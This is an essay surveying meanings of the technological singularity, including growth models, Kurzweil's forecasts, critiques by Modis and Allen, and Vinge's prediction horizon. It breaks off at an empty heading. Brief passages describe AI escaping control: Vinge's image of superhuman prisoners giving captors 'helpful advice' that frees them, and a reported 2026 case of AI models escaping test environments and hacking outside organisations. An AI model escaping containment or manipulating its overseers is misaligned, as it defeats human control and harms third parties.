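# The technological singularity: what it means and how scientists define and judge it

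## Where the word comes from and how its meanings are sorted

The technological singularity is a hypothesised turning point in history caused by technology. People who use the term disagree about what that turning point would be. Some mean that technical change speeds up until human institutions cannot keep up. Others mean the arrival of minds smarter than any human, a point past which nobody can forecast anything, or a burst of growth in the world economy. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, so much of the disagreement over "the singularity" is between people who are talking about different things.

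A few terms recur in all versions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. If that process speeds up until machines far exceed human ability, the result is an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Some reference works, including the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion*, treat "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as two names for one event. Distinguishing them is safer because none of these steps guarantees the next. An AGI could arrive without improving itself much, and self-improvement could slow down as each gain becomes harder to find.

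### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value or stops behaving well in some other way. For example, the function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for a place where their description of space and time fails. *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in spacetime, which many people picture as its edge, and says the idea is hard to define precisely. The familiar example is the centre of a black hole. When the core of a very massive star collapses, theory predicts a point of infinite density and zero volume, which Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Black Holes* presents as a serious problem for our understanding of matter. The physicist Stephen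 Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at this point "our ability to predict the future would break down".

The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole from behind which nothing, not even light, can escape. An observer outside therefore receives no signal from the far side. General relativity still works at the horizon, where it gives finite values for the curvature of space and time, but it fails at the centre. Writers on technology have borrowed both the horizon and the centre as images, often for the same idea.

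### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematical sense matters because two kinds of growth that look alike for years can end quite differently. Let I be the level of some quantity, such as machine intelligence or economic output, and let its speed of growth depend on its level:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here k sets the pace of growth, and p sets how strongly growth drives further growth. In this example, I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

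| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | formula no longer applies |

With p = 1 the solution is I = e^(0.1t). The quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, doubling every 6.9 years. It reaches about 22,000 after a century and never becomes infinite. With p = 2 the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The percentage rate now rises with the level, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into the first 10 years, so the quantity reaches a finite-time singularity at year 10. For any p above 1, the singularity occurs at year 1/(k(p − 1)), which with these numbers is year 20 for p = 1.5 and year 100 for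 p = 1.1.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) gives a simple mechanism that would make p equal 2. He assumes that AI improves at a rate proportional to its current level multiplied by the intelligence of the engineers who build it. While the engineers are human, their intelligence stays fixed and AI grows exponentially. Once AI does the engineering, its level enters the product twice, and growth becomes hyperbolic. This assumes that intelligence is a single number that multiplies research speed in strict proportion, and Kendiukhov shows that other assumptions remove the infinity. He also points out that the present trend can't show which form of the rule is right, because each form can reproduce today's growth rate with some value of k. Similarly, the two curves in the table are at 1.65 and 2 in year 5,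 a gap that rough data could easily hide.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, works through examples that go back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. If knowledge X grows at the rate (1 + log X)·X, then X is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, X is instead exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date can therefore depend on a small change in an assumption that nobody knows how to measure.

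Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complains that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He argues that an infinity in a growth formula is better read as a sign that the formula stops applying and some other process takes over. Kendiukhov agrees that real AI cannot reach infinity, yet he prefers the "strong" singularity, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time, to the "weak" one, in which it exceeds human intelligence, because the strong definition avoids the question of how to compare the two intelligences. A major drawback is that nobody could ever observe a strong singularity, only the growth that might lead up to one.

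### History of the term

The phrase first appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". Ulam did not date the conversation, and his sentence about it does not mention intelligent machines.

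Ulam's text does not support treating these words as von Neumann's own definition, though later writers often present them that way. Ulam puts a remark of von Neumann's in quotation marks in the sentence just before, but he uses none here and does not say which of the two men chose the word "singularity". According to the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), Ulam sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, warning that he had written it in haste. The draft already contained the singularity sentence, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

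"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the theory of complex functions for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men would have known this meaning. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the technological use of the word comes from black holes, not mathematics. That seems doubtful for the 1958 sentence, since physicists adopted the name "black hole" only in the 1960s.

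Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry includes an extract from a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that the creation of intelligences greater than ours would be a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge calls that column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and the dictionary's editors have found no earlier printed use in this sense. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, but the property he wanted to convey, that people cannot see past the transition, belongs to the horizon.

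Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought it described something slightly different. In the 2001 interview, he took von Neumann to mean that technology would become so advanced that the situation was unknowable. For Vinge, the cause had to be technology creating something smarter than human beings.

The word spread slowly at first, through fiction. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), as the SF Encyclopedia recounts, characters in suspended time sleep through an implied singularity. His essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), gave the idea its standard statement. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near*, a book about accelerating change. The meaning had begun to change well before 2005. In a 1989 story in *Analog*, another science-fiction magazine, a character credits Vinge with the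 idea but explains it as a time when people can no longer keep up with the rate of change, and doesn't mention superhuman minds. By 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker* was using "the Singularity" for the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind, or stronger, which is closer to AGI than to anything Ulam wrote.

### Sorting the meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, was frustrated that people mixed up different meanings of "singularity", so he divided them into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described each school as having a modest core claim and a strong claim, and this distinction matters more than the schools' names.

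The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when particular inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky's second school is Event Horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future will differ in kind from the present once technology improves on them. Its strong claim is that the future will then be absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a superhuman mind's choices would require being at least as clever as that mind. The Intelligence Explosion school starts from the idea that intelligence produces technology, which could in turn produce more intelligence. Its strong claim is that every improvement triggers, on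 average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. The forecaster contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by predicting at all, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim by assuming that the old pace continues once faster minds do the work. The example is convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves out the milder tension between those two claims. The surge up to the limits of physics in the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is itself a forecast about a period that, under the strong Event Horizon claim, can't be forecast.

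If each improvement in the chain reaction triggers 1.1 more and every round takes the same time, growth is only exponential. A finite-time singularity also requires the rounds to get shorter.

Sandberg counted more meanings than Yudkowsky, nine in all, and attached proponents to most of them.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
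| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
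| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Change stops accelerating and begins to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any |

The list is useful partly because some of its entries are nearly opposites. The inflexion-point reading defines the singularity as the moment of fastest change, after which change slows, which is roughly the reverse of what Good or Kurzweil had in mind. Yudkowsky refused to count that reading as a school, objecting that it has a definition but no argument about why the moment matters or what follows from it.

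Sandberg thought that most of the literature falls into three groups (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence), and he credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with making that division in 1998. He noted that even within one group, authors differ over whether the change involves the whole economy or one small group that pulls ahead, and whether it happens on the timescale of computers or of centuries. He concluded that long series of historical data can help in judging claims about accelerating change, but probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to show up in the data beforehand.

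Eden, who runs the Sapience Project, a London think tank, instead concluded from several years of work that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He defines acceleration as a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it lasts hours or decades. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above ours that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

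This is a helpful summary of what the best-known authors expect, but it is too strong as a claim about every careful account. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level and passes through the narrow human range so quickly that people experience it as a jump. This scenario includes superintelligence and a turning point, but no acceleration. Ulam's sentence leaves out superintelligence and describes only acceleration and a turning point, yet Eden calls it the canonical definition when he explains discontinuity. An earlier overview, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), defined the singularity only as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. Eden later explained that he and his colleagues had taken superintelligence to be implied.

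Discontinuity is the weakest of the three meanings. A change spread over decades is not a discontinuity in the mathematician's sense. The blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* makes this objection using the example of language, whose growth put poetry beyond the grasp of earlier proto-humans, though nobody could name the second at which a language capable of Shakespeare arose. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, but denies that the arrival of superintelligence would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier steps in the growth of complex systems. Eden considers his objection powerful.

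### Machines or enhanced humans

Eden's other distinction, which has held up better, is between machines that could become superintelligent and people who could do so by merging with their technology through brain interfaces, drugs or altered biology. Vinge's definition always allowed for both. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that technology might let us "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Evidence for one route can be almost worthless for judging the other. For example, a better language model brings nobody closer to a memory implant that works, and an advance in neurosurgery would not show that software can redesign itself.

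Eden adds that authors usually describe the machine version as a threat and the human version as an escape from disease and ageing, and he blames much of the confusion in public debate on people who mix up the two. This contrast reflects how authors write about the two routes more than the routes themselves. In 1993, Vinge examined the amplification of human intelligence in the hope that it would be a safer route, but he ended up unsure that it was, partly because a reviewer had pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a rather sinister elite.

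## The singularity as accelerating technological change

The accelerating-change version of the singularity is the best known, and it doesn't depend on any single breakthrough. Ray Kurzweil, who worked on text and speech recognition, has defended this view in books and essays for more than three decades, and much of the debate about it centers on his arguments.

### Kurzweil's definition and dates

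In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life changes irreversibly. In his account, growth rates stay finite, but the curve looks vertical to anyone who hasn't enhanced their mind. He expected people to keep up by merging with their technology until no distinction between human and machine remained.

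Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that in 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and can't tell which is which. He counts a pass only under the strict rules that he and Mitch Kapor drew up for a bet. He thinks a machine able to pass would already exceed the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this to seem human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes a broader prediction, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is a much harder standard because it includes physical work such as plumbing, which a machine could be unable to do even if it passed any test of conversation.

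The singularity itself comes in 2045. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept both dates but changed some of what surrounds them.

| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| What the singularity is | A period of extremely rapid change | An event in which people merge with AI |
| Turing test | By the end of the 2020s | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | Around 2045 |
| How minds expand | Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries | Virtual neurons in the cloud, with a link to the brain |
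| Doubling time of computing power per dollar | About one year | About sixteen months |

In the newer book, he also stresses that the word is a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. He expects brains to be linked to the cloud in the 2030s and minds to be "many millions-fold" larger by 2045. The new definition makes the date depend much more on brain interfaces. If superhuman AI transformed the world by 2045 but nobody's brain was linked to it, the forecast would arguably be right by the 2005 definition and wrong by the 2024 one.

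### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the speed-up to a law of the same name. He presents it as a claim about evolution in general, with technology continuing what biology began. In his account, the methods produced at one stage are used to build the next, so progress grows exponentially. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.

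Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches a limit. Engineers then switch to another method, and growth continues. Kurzweil calls such a switch a paradigm shift and estimates that the rate of these shifts doubles every decade.

His best evidence comes from computing. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through every change of technology, and it rose at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

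This is a better argument than an appeal to Moore's law, which covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and didn't think this mattered. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, but that shows only that one method must end, and four earlier methods ended without stopping the trend.

He also argues, plausibly, that experts miss such trends because they assume the current pace will continue. He recalls that in 1990, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. If output doubles every year, thirteen or fourteen years are enough.

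However, the record is no reason to think that a successor must always arrive in time. All five technologies come from one field, the one where the trend is most impressive. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, even though passengers still want shorter flights.

The mathematics of the law is simple. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, uses W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to V:

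V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and multiplies the growth of knowledge by it. The solution becomes

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential. Kurzweil also considers hyperbolic growth but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the double exponential matches his data.

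So far, computing power per dollar has grown much more slowly than the double exponential predicted. The formula in the appendix, which Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, predicts a roughly 220,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's own figure for the actual increase over about the same period is 11,200-fold after inflation.

He made a similar forecast in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), saying that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in 25 years. That requires a doubling every ten months. At the sixteen-month doubling time he now reports, the same improvement would take 40 years. These comparisons are rough because he did not always use the same measure of computing, but a shortfall of about twenty times is hard to explain that way. Exponential growth has continued since 2005,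 but without the expected rise in the growth rate.

### Where 2045 comes from

Exponential growth alone doesn't single out a date. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", where the curve stops looking flat and starts to rise steeply. In 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he placed the start of the steep part in the early 2020s. But the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. If you plot ten years of annual doubling, the curve seems to take off around year 7. If you plot a hundred years of the same growth, it seems to take off around year 97, and year 7 is in the flat part. A double exponential has a rising growth rate, but no special year either.

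Dating the singularity requires choosing a threshold and calculating when the curve crosses it. Kurzweil based his threshold on the computing power of human brains. He estimated that one brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. By the appendix's formula, $1,000 buys the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and of all ten billion around 2049. In the main text of the 2005 book, he moved the later milestone to the mid-2040s. If the world then spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the computing power of all human brains every year. He considered that change profound enough to count as the singularity, and set the date at 2045.

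Other reasonable choices give other dates. Kurzweil expected machines to match the combined capacity of all living humans by the early 2030s, but he did not yet consider this a singularity. The appendix also mentions a higher estimate for the brain, 10^19, which applies to a simulation that captures more detail in every neuron and connection. With that estimate, the date when $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a human brain moves from 2023 to the early 2030s.

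The growth rate matters even more. The computing power that $1,000 buys must double 33 times to go from the equivalent of one brain to that of ten billion. Under the formula, this takes 26 years, but at sixteen months per doubling it takes 44. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that progress had kept to schedule. The 2045 date is best read as a combination of his judgement about how much computing would be transformative and a growth rate that has turned out to be too high.

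Another common complaint about Kurzweil's numbers is less fair, because it applies to a loose illustration of his law and not to the law itself. In 2005 he wrote that twenty years of progress at the 2000 pace would take only fourteen years, and the next twenty only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the series and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and infinite progress would have to happen by 2028. But Kurzweil's rule is that the pace doubles every decade. This gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly and never add up to a finite total.

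### Milestones in evolution and history

Kurzweil's other line of evidence starts with the origin of life, long before any technology. He listed what he considered the key events from then to the present, and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the first of the two happened, on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. On this chart, two billion years separate the origin of life from cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

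To address the concern that he had picked events that fit the trend, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The line became thicker, because the compilers disagreed about dates and about which events to include, but the trend remained. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled two of the fifteen lists, then grouped similar events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. They begin with the Milky Way and end in the mid-twentieth century with the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy.

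Agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks. In a straight line like this, the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the time since that event. Anyone who remembers the recent past in more detail than the distant past will produce a list with this pattern. A historian writing in 1900 could have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

Modis objects that the lists over-count recent milestones, and Kurzweil's own chart supports him. It gives the computer and the personal computer a point each, just as it does the first reptiles and the first mammals. Combining many lists removes the quirks of individual compilers but not any bias they share, and all of them were looking back from roughly the same point in history.

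The straight line also fits badly with Kurzweil's own theory, because an exponential speed-up would appear as a curve on these axes. A straight line implies hyperbolic acceleration, in which the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time remaining before a specific date and reach zero on that date. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a separate list of phases, from the beginnings of life to the information revolution, and found that each lasted a little over a third as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the phases would shrink to zero length at about 2004.

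Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted both sets of milestones to the rule

milestones per year = C/(T − t)

where t is the year, T is the year in which the rate would become infinite, and C is a constant close to 2. Modis's milestones gave 2029 for T, and Panov's gave 2027, close to the date in a well-known 1960 formula for world population. With these numbers, the rule implies one milestone a century around 1830 and one a decade around 2010. It is hard to name events since 2000 that belong in a series with the origin of life and arrived that often.

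Korotayev interprets the late 2020s as a turning point after which the pace of evolution slows, not as a burst of unprecedented change. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had already fitted a levelling-off curve to his own milestones and concluded that the rate of change had reached its maximum. Unlike Kurzweil, who expects an explosion of change, these two, who are among those who analysed the milestones most closely, expect a slowdown.

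### S-curves

Modis's wider objection is that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Real growth follows an S-curve, which starts out exponentially, slows as it approaches a ceiling, and stops. An S-curve is nearly impossible to tell from an exponential early on. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and it is still growing at more than 90% of that rate by the time an exponential would have doubled three times. Modis estimates that a process at Kurzweil's "knee" will grow only about another hundredfold.

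Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he claims that each new technology starts another S-curve on top of the old one, and that together the curves form an exponential. He accepts that physics ultimately limits computing, but calculates that the limit is trillions of times higher than the computing power needed for the singularity.

The disagreement therefore depends on how high the ceiling is and whether new technologies keep replacing those that reach their limits. Data from the early part of a growth curve can't settle either question. Modis has not shown that computing has a low ceiling. Kurzweil's 2005 definition requires all of human life to change, but he has not shown that medicine, energy or human institutions share computing's high ceiling.

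### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps. They argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in that detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

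Allen and Greaves argued instead that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They called this the complexity brake, in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). In their view, better scans would not remove the difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose complete anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowing how all the parts work together.

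Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as its wiring suggests, because its design has to fit in the genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that relevant to the brain. The same circuits repeat many times, so researchers need to understand the pattern, not every copy. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. On one benchmark for planning problems, fifteen years of faster processors had increased speed by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

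The point about algorithms is a good one, though a single benchmark can't show that all software improves at that rate. The genome argument is less convincing. The genome's size limits how much information it takes to specify a newborn brain, but we can infer little from it about how hard it is to work out what that brain does. Very short computer programs can behave in ways nobody fully understands, and a genome produces an adult mind only with a body and years of experience.

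Since then, AI has advanced by a route that neither side focused on. Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to understand every region of the brain in detail by 2025, and they don't. The systems he praised in 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini, learned from enormous collections of text, without a map of the brain. This approach is closest to building an equivalent of the brain from scratch, which Allen and Greaves also thought unlikely to produce human-level AI by 2045. They may well have been right about neuroscience, but slow progress there is no longer much of a reason to expect slow progress in AI.

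### Acceleration without a special next step

Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating but sees nothing special in the next step, and he bases his objection on a physical measurement. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he measures complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, so he does not have to choose milestones. The Sun's figure is only about 2 ergs per second per gram, because it is so massive. The figure is about 20,000 for a human body and about 150,000 for a human brain. Chaisson finds that it rises from galaxies and stars through living things to human society, and that the rise has sped up.

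Chaisson's measure is better than a list of events in that anyone can calculate it, but it is a poor guide to intelligence, since a jet engine scores far higher than a brain. His objection also concerns importance on the scale of the universe. A transition that is routine by that standard can still end a species' way of life, so his argument gives people little reason to worry less, or hope for less, than Kurzweil does.

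### A recent defence

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) also connects technology with evolution, but it bases its argument on a mechanism instead of a trend. Erden thinks current AI methods can't deliver what futurists expect. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large number of adjustable values, and training it on a new task changes those values and wipes out earlier skills. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, but the stock of examples keeps growing for as long as the system learns. They also can't follow what happens inside the network well enough to repair or replace one part of it.

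Erden sees a parallel with twentieth-century evolutionary theory, which had trouble explaining the structure of organisms and their bursts of rapid change. Evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how changes in development produce new forms, helped explain both. Organisms keep their core processes intact and change when and where those processes operate. They also produce variation where they need it. A growing brain, for example, makes too many connections and then prunes them. An AI built on this pattern would protect old skills as separate modules, recombine them, and grow new parts when it met something unfamiliar. It could then keep adding to knowledge, which Erden believes would make an AI-driven singularity "a grounded prospect".

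This version has the advantage over extrapolated curves of specifying something engineers could build and test. For now it rests mainly on an analogy and on what Erden describes as promising early work. It also undercuts part of Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil sees today's language models as encouraging steps towards general intelligence and thinks cheaper computing will drive almost every coming breakthrough. If Erden is right, more computing power won't be enough without a different way of learning, and trends in computing per dollar can't be used to predict when somebody will find one.

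## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Kurzweil extends his growth curves to 2045 and describes life after the singularity. Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could describe it. In his version of the singularity, technology creates minds greater than ours, and people can't foresee what a world run by those minds would be like. This limit on prediction matters more in his version than the shape of any growth curve.

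### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this far faster still would, he thought, begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

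Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt the difficulty of prediction first, because their job was to tell specific stories about what technology might do. Galactic empires had once seemed to be the only ones that belonged to a posthuman age, but writers came to see interplanetary empires that way too, and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge named four routes to greater-than-human minds. Researchers could build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single intelligence. People could become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists could also improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the hardware trend. Enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such machines "within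 thirty years," so he gave specific years instead. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

That window is close to specialists' hardware forecasts at the time. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and closing the larger one takes 50. Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware. He kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), when friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule.

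He also listed signs that people might notice beforehand. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He said this took decades when he began writing but only about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The event would probably unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

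These signs are not specific enough to show much. Ordinary automation also moves up into skilled work, and the internet would spread ideas faster even without superhuman minds. How surprised people are depends on how well they prepared. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* connects Vinge's remark about surprise with incidents that came to light in July 2026, in which AI models escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, thought one incident showed only that the developers had failed to isolate the system properly.

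Vinge's sign that no singularity was coming is more useful because it has a date and a cause. In that case, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, once engineers could no longer automate the design of ever more complex machines. The clock speeds of individual processors did stall in the mid-2000s, but mainly because of heat, and total computing power kept growing as engineers put more processors on each chip.

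### How much of the future would be hidden

Vinge's idea has a weak form, in which forecasts become less reliable once superhuman minds arrive, and a strong form, in which nobody can say anything about what follows. Vinge moved between the two, though his "opaque wall" suggests the strong form. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate to clarify the idea. He invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them before two weeks of open discussion on an email list (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). During that discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two points (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He said that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is the weak form, and Hanson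 complained that it seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Vinge's dates and warning signs are consistent even with the strong claim because they concern the period before the singularity, but his statements about what comes after it are not. In 1993 he expected progress to become much more rapid after the event. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange information much faster than speech allows, and that they could copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also hoped people could set initial conditions that would make the outcome less hostile, which makes sense only if they know something about how those conditions affect what follows. In 1998 he admitted that he liked to speculate about the posthuman world, usually after acknowledging that he "shouldn't have any business doing so".

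Vinge's argument about confinement shows where the strong claim is wrong. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He was confident that, over years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, even though he did not know what the advice would be.

In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Only someone who played at its level could predict its moves, but even a beginner playing against it could predict that it would win.

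The beginner knows what a chess computer is trying to do, but people might not know the goals of a superhuman mind. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), gives a reason to think that something about such minds could still be predictable. In a society of many competing minds, those that seek computing resources will tend to spread and the rest will dwindle, whatever goals their designers started with. An outsider could then expect competition for resources without understanding the minds' reasoning. This prediction depends on there being competitors, and Hutter accepts that a world run as one organism, or under one powerful government, could look quite different.

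Hal Finney, a contributor to the 1998 debate, made a more modest case by comparing us to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, which often helps it escape a person with a net. Fleas and lice have lived off us for ages. Their inborn picture of the world is accurate about the few things they need to know, and Finney thought our picture of posthuman minds might be accurate in the same limited way. This is enough to refute the claim that we can predict nothing at all about such minds, but it offers little comfort. Natural selection adapted those insects to people over a very long time and still did not prepare them for insecticide, and people meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have no such history.

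The strong claim is therefore false as stated, because a few broad forecasts still hold, including those that follow from physical limits such as the speed of light. The weak claim remains plausible, and if it is true, people could still be unable to predict much of what they care about most, such as how they would live and who would make decisions.

### Observers inside and outside

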